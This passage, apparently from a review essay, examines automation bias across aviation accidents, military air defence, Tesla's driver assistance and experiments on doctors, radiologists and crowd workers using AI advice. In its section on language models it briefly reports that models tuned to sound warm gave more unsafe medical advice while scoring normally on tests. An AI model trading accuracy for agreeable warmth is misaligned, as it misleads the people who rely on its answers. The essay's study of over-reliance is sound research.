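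A lack of manual skill is a third possible cause. The investigators described the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that a pilot with more practice at flying the 777 by hand would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide for more manual flight in training and in normal service. However, the pilot was still training as a captain on the 777, so a lack of skill on that aircraft is not evidence that automation had eroded a skill the pilot once had.

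### Air France 447 and the loss of skill

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises the French investigation. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, although a computer voice was calling out "stall".

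A commission error may have contributed to this accident. The French investigators suggested that the flight director, which displayed guidance at times, may have led the crew to think their control movements were right. The crew could not have been relying on the autopilot during the stall, because it was off. The accident also does not involve an omission error in the sense used here, because the automation alerted the crew to the problem.

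Complexity probably made the stall harder to recognise. Kahn and colleagues describe a flurry of alerts that overwhelmed the pilots. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid, and it could start again when the nose came down. A pilot who correctly lowered the nose might therefore hear the warning return and think this had made matters worse.

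Airbus aircraft normally prevent the pilot from stalling them, but this protection was lost along with the speed data. There is no good evidence that the crew thought it was still working, which would have been the same kind of mistake as the Asiana pilot's.

Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's protective approach had made pilots too dependent on automation and so eroded their skills. The crash alone cannot establish this, because nobody had measured how well these pilots could handle a similar failure before they became used to automation. Large gaps in training could produce the same behaviour, since few airline pilots had practised recovering from a stall at cruising altitude.

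In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The researchers did not follow the pilots over several years, so they could not prove that these abilities had declined. But the results suggest that an occasional landing by hand may not be enough practice.

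Loss of skill differs from over-reliance because even pilots who rely on automation only as much as its performance warrants can lose skill. If an autopilot fails once in a career, using it on nearly every flight is reasonable, but doing so still leaves the pilot out of practice when it fails.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had added MCAS partly to prevent stalls and had not told pilots about it before the first crash. By the second, Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions for dealing with the problem.

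Kahn and colleagues cite an NTSB review of both crashes and of a third flight on which the crew kept control. On all three, the pilots reacted differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed when it assessed how dangerous an MCAS fault would be.

Automation bias does not explain these accidents well. The crews were struggling against the automation, like the crew at Nagoya, and the Lion Air pilots could not have trusted a system too much when they did not know about it. The crashes are a strong argument against hidden dependencies, which can be deadly, but they do not show that this kind of complexity makes pilots rely on automation too much.

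Better monitoring might have prevented the Asiana crash, but the Lion Air pilots would still not have known what was moving the nose. More practice at manual flying might have helped both crews, though a pilot still has to identify a fault before choosing the right response. Grouping all these accidents under "over-reliance" would hide these differences and overstate the evidence for it.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

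More automated airliners crash less often, whereas the opposite might be expected if automation made crews dangerously over-reliant overall. Airbus publishes a regular analysis of accidents that divides jet airliners into four generations: early jets, jets with more developed autopilots, jets with glass cockpits and flight management systems, and jets that also have computerised flight controls to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before.

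Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it sells fourth-generation aircraft and promotes their protections as a safety feature. That is a reason to be careful about the explanation for the accident counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Newer aircraft also have more reliable engines and better warnings of terrain and other traffic, and pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Comparing generations within a single year removes some of these differences, but older aircraft may still fly for poorer airlines or into less well-equipped airports.

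Even a fair comparison of total accident rates would not settle whether over-reliance grows with complexity. Suppose an older type has ten fatal accidents in ten million flights, one of them due to over-reliance, and a newer type has three in the same number of flights, two of them due to over-reliance. Accidents from over-reliance have doubled, yet the newer type is much safer. The fall in accident rates is good evidence that over-reliance has not cancelled out the benefits of newer aircraft, but over-reliance could still have become more common.

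The Flight Deck Automation Working Group reached a similarly mixed view in its report for the FAA, *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group called commercial aviation the safest transport system in the world and credited automation with part of the improvement in safety. It also concluded from accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Mode confusion was still occurring 17 years after the FAA's 1996 report raised it.

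The group separately listed weaknesses in manual flying, including recovering from stalls and taking over after the automation disconnects. It also found that closely integrated systems, and new features added to older aircraft, had introduced complexity that sometimes confused pilots. For the long term, it recommended reducing the number and complexity of autopilot modes and giving pilots clearer feedback when a mode changes.

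These findings carry weight because the group had access to many kinds of data and included people from Boeing, Airbus, airlines and a pilots' union, who had different interests. But Sarter and Woods were also members, so the group's conclusions about modes are not fully independent of their research.

The group also noted that its evidence was biased, because most safety data describe things that went wrong and few sources record pilots preventing an accident. The group found that pilots frequently deal with risks in normal service and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

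Sarter's FAA-funded 2024 review suggests that monitoring was still a problem a decade later. She found widespread agreement that pilots need to monitor better, but little knowledge of what good monitoring looks like for a two-person crew. Existing guidance mostly described the results pilots should achieve, without explaining where or when to look. She did not estimate whether over-reliance had become more or less common.

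### Different designs and different rules

Kahn and colleagues studied how design, organisation and individual users affect automation bias by comparing systems in service. In aviation, they compared Airbus's "hard" limits, which stop a pilot from taking the aircraft outside its safe range, with Boeing's "soft" limits, which a pilot can override. They concluded that neither approach is necessarily better and either can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly.

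The comparison cannot establish which design leads to less over-reliance. Both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records, and accidents are too rare and varied to isolate the effect of the limits. Air France 447 and the 737 MAX are also unrepresentative of the two approaches. The Airbus had lost its normal stall protection, and Kahn and colleagues argue that MCAS may have departed from Boeing's principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. The cases do show how each kind of design can mislead a crew, which is useful for deciding what to test in a simulator.

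Their military comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of organisation. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can identify threats and fire missiles automatically. The Army's guidance made automatic operation the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. The Navy expected sailors to identify aircraft themselves even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

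During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of them, the system was only partly automatic, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a misidentified target. This resembles a commission error and is strong evidence that requiring human approval does not guarantee an independent check.

Putting people in charge did not prevent errors with Aegis. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack. Unlike the Patriot shootings, which might have been prevented by questioning the automation more, this one might have been prevented by following it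 more closely.

The contrast supports the idea that an organisation's rules and training affect how people use similar equipment, but it does not show how large the effect is. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars, and Patriot crews also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. A stronger test would be to give similar crews the same simulated targets under the two sets of rules.

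Organisations can also defer to a computer when there is no time pressure. Kahn and colleagues describe a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence of errors, even though this meant believing that hundreds of these people were stealing. Automation bias may not be the only explanation, because the organisation may also have wanted to protect its reputation and its investment in the system.

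Tesla's driver assistance is a clearer example of people relying on automation that they should be supervising. The system can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Shortly before the system's first fatal US crash in 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested it and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use. He was therefore not confused about how to use the system, but other drivers may be, because they need no special training and may take the name "Full Self-Driving" literally.

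The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Tesla's Autopilot features. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention.

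These crashes show that the problem occurs on real roads but, like aviation incident reports, they cannot show how common it is. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, into both the steering feature and the update. Comparing crashes per mile on similar roads before and after the update would test the new warnings better than counting the drivers who still ignored them.

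## Do the aviation findings hold for machine learning and language models?

People, including trained professionals, make more mistakes when a machine-learning system gives them wrong advice, as the aviation research found with cockpit aids. Researchers have tested few of the features that distinguish these systems from cockpit aids, so they know much less about whether those features make over-reliance worse.

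Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that generate text.

### How the advice differs from a cockpit message

A cockpit alerting system has a fixed list of messages, and its engineers can work out most of the ways it might fail. A language model, by contrast, can solve a hard problem and then fail at a simple one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" in this sense. It adds that mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical standard of reliability, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances about AI.

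This makes over-reliance harder to judge and to avoid, because users often don't have a good measure of how well a language model performs on their task. Published test scores may not help much. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as unadjusted models on standard tests.

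Unlike the false engine-fire message, a language model can also give reasons for a wrong answer. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a generated explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer, so the reader has to check the explanation too. Reading a model's reasons does not give a doctor the second source that a pilot has when comparing a message with a gauge.

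Tasks are often more open-ended as well. A pilot accepts or rejects a single instruction, while someone who asks a language model for a long document receives hundreds of claims, any of which could be wrong. Users also often have no equivalent of the always-accurate gauges in Skitka's experiments. Both differences should increase verification complexity.

Some of the Boeing 737 pilots whom Sarter and Woods surveyed lost confidence in a flight director that behaved unpredictably, and users of an erratic language model might do the same. The aviation findings therefore do not imply that people will rely on AI too much.

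### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

The experiment closest to the aviation studies is a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors saw the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

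Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. Participating doctors given the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed ones.

Those averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because only half of the flawed group's cases contained a planted error. If both groups performed equally well on the unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered cases was about 62%, a drop of 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their accuracy dropped by about 41 points.

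However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the drop may be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Suppose unaided doctors would have put the right diagnosis first 80% of the time. Correct recommendations would then have raised that rate by about 10 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 18, not 29. Other evidence indicates that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

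All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Their errors fit Mosier's finding that training did not protect airline crews, but the course may still have reduced their errors, since the study had no untrained doctors for comparison.

A later trial of the same kind produced evidence for a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95%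 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a traffic light can show which recommendations need checking, much as McGuirl and Sarter's display of an icing aid's confidence did for pilots. The light may not have made the doctors check more carefully, since they could also have improved by simply following it. If so, they were relying on a better machine and would be no safer when the light was wrong.

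The light may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. Other models can probably spot planted errors, but Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. Models that do the checking can also rely too much on their tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) extended the idea of automation bias to language models that inspect computer code with help from an analysis program. The models accepted the program's false assurances of safety more readily than its false alarms.

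### Do fluent reasons make errors harder to catch?

Many writers worry that language models are especially misleading because they sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone, and each of the other three received advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The first format was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second was a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the third was a step-by-step account of how the evidence led to one diagnosis.

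A more detailed argument did not always make a wrong answer more persuasive. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of the answers from radiologists with the step-by-step account matched it, similar to the 25–31% for those with the bare diagnosis. With the list, 63–80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. Overall, radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while neither of the other formats made a significant difference.

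These percentages probably overstate how often the radiologists deferred to GPT-4. A radiologist who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone still counts as following the advice, and a model's mistakes are often ones a person might make too.

The comparison between formats is also uneven because the radiologists in the three groups saw different sets of wrong answers, some of which may have been easier to reject. Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4's answers unedited, and it was wrong on five cases with the bare diagnosis, seven with the list (counting only the top diagnosis) and four with the step-by-step account. The advantage of the step-by-step account persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though that left fewer cases to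 compare.

So the result is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters, but weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning protects people. It also doesn't resolve the concern about fluency, because all of the formats were fluent. A direct test would present the same wrong diagnosis with a hesitant explanation and with a confident one.

Research on other kinds of explanation is less encouraging. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

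### When rejecting an answer takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people let AI errors pass to save themselves work. They recruited 2,784 paid participants in the US through the website Prolific. Each participant judged whether an AI had correctly extracted a greenhouse gas emissions figure from each of ten tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the errors.

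Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong answer as incorrect. The others also had to type in the right figure, which made rejecting an answer more work than accepting it. As the researchers had predicted, this group rejected fewer answers and accepted more of the wrong ones.

But they also rejected fewer of the correct answers, so they were no less accurate overall. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more inclined to accept the AI's suggestions, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That shift would be harmful where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as with a wrong drug dose.

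This effort differs from verification complexity because the extra work came after the check. A pilot who doubts a flight computer's route faces both, first working out that the route is poor and then programming a better one.

Beck and colleagues also varied the first three answers, making them all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no effect on how people treated the next seven. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students who saw the aid fail early were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis, but those students knew that the aid had failed. Beck's participants apparently had only their own reading of the tables to judge the answers by, so anyone who accepted the three wrong answers had no reason to become suspicious.

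The tables served as a gauge that was always right and always on the screen, so the experiment partly tests whether having such a gauge helps. People caught 82% of errors where the AI garbled a number and about 77% of those where it took a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors where the figure was in the table but broke one of the rules for what to count.

Beck and colleagues had no group that did the task without AI, so their results don't establish that people defer to AI when checking is hard. The participants may not have understood the rules. One of the tables supports this explanation. The AI's answer for it was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge. Participants who were deferring to the AI would have accepted the answer, but only 21% did.

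Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week or more earlier, and those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong answers. Bailey and Scerbo also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it less well. Neither result proves that a favourable attitude causes errors, because careful people may be more sceptical in general.

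### Pathologists and a ten-second limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied pathology experts doing a routine part of their job. The 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

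The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one.

The researchers used a cut-off of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for a common type of DNA test. They counted a judgement as a case of automation bias if it was on the correct side of the cut-off in the first round and moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI, in the second. They found 38 cases among 560 judgements, or about 7%. Another 29 judgements moved from wrong to right in agreement with the AI.

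The share of wrong suggestions that overturned a correct judgement must be higher than 7%, because the 560 judgements include those for which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, and none of these could have counted as automation bias. But estimates of this kind vary a lot, and some of the 38 would probably have crossed the cut-off in a second round without AI. A group that judged the images twice unaided would have shown how many.

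There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues report that time pressure made them more severe, because the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. With so few cases, though, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a blend of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Without the time limit, the expert's estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. As in the face-matching experiment, this may have been a sensible adjustment rather than over-reliance, because the experts were less accurate when rushed, while the AI's accuracy did not change.

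### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do, a failure on an easy task should surprise them and make them trust it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

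Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents).

The participants bid less for the tool when it had failed more often, but perhaps not by enough. If their own instructions to the tool were always good enough, a chance to use it was worth about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Poor instructions would reduce both values and make the fall in value smaller, so the comparison can't establish whether people used the tool too much or too little.

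People in the experiment were not noticeably put off by a tool that failed on easy tasks, which is reassuring about one aspect of jagged performance. But they could see the pattern, because all of the failures were at one end of the scale. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how easily people can learn a pattern may matter more than whether it resembles human performance. A tool that fails without any visible pattern would be closer to what worries people about language models.

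Bidding to use a tool is also different from accepting what it produces. The participants saw none of their own diagrams until the end, so they had no chance to catch or miss a mistake. The experiment used a generative tool, but it provides little evidence about omission or commission errors in open-ended work. Anthis and colleagues note that much of the earlier evidence came from tools that offered a simple choice, and that it is unclear how far those findings apply to long documents or computer programs.

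### Do crowd workers exaggerate the problem?

Many experiments on AI advice use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. They have little to lose if an answer is wrong and earn more per hour by finishing quickly. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suspected that this explains why studies of AI explanations disagree about automation bias.

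The survey counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of those that found it, crowd workers did tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In two, experts did tasks that were not part of their work. In three, experts did a task from their own job, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. (These add up to ten studies, not nine, and the survey does not explain the difference.) The four studies that found no automation bias also had experts doing their own kind of work.

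Besides differing from experts in motivation, crowd workers know less about the subject, so they have less reason to trust their own judgement over the computer's. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found bias involved predicting the future, which is harder than describing the present. Any of these differences could produce the pattern, and the survey did not test them separately.

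To encourage accuracy, Beck and colleagues offered half of the crowd workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no difference, but this was a weak test because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only about 7.5 pence from it, on top of a fee of £1.95. The workers do not seem to have been careless. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and a few sent messages saying they found the work interesting.

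The aviation experiments are evidence against the idea that automation bias occurs mainly because people have no stake in the outcome. Airline pilots were doing their own job when they acted on the false engine-fire message and followed wrong advice about icing. They knew nobody could die in a simulator, but they had trained for years to treat such situations as real. In the engine-fire study, they did no better than Skitka's students.

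A similar counterexample from medicine predates the current generation of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

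The radiologists were experts doing their own kind of work, and the effect was substantial. As in the trial of doctors in Pakistan, the study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. It does suggest that expertise helps. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight, although only two of their 28 participants had worked in the field for less than five years.

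Experiments with crowd workers may therefore overstate how much a professional would defer to AI, mainly because crowd workers know less. But the experiments with professionals may understate the problem. The advice given to doctors was wrong in three cases out of six, the suggestions given to radiologists in 12 out of 50, and GPT-4's top diagnosis in 20–35% of cases. Such frequent errors probably kept people alert, as in the early laboratory studies, whereas a doctor whose AI has been right for months has had no such warning.
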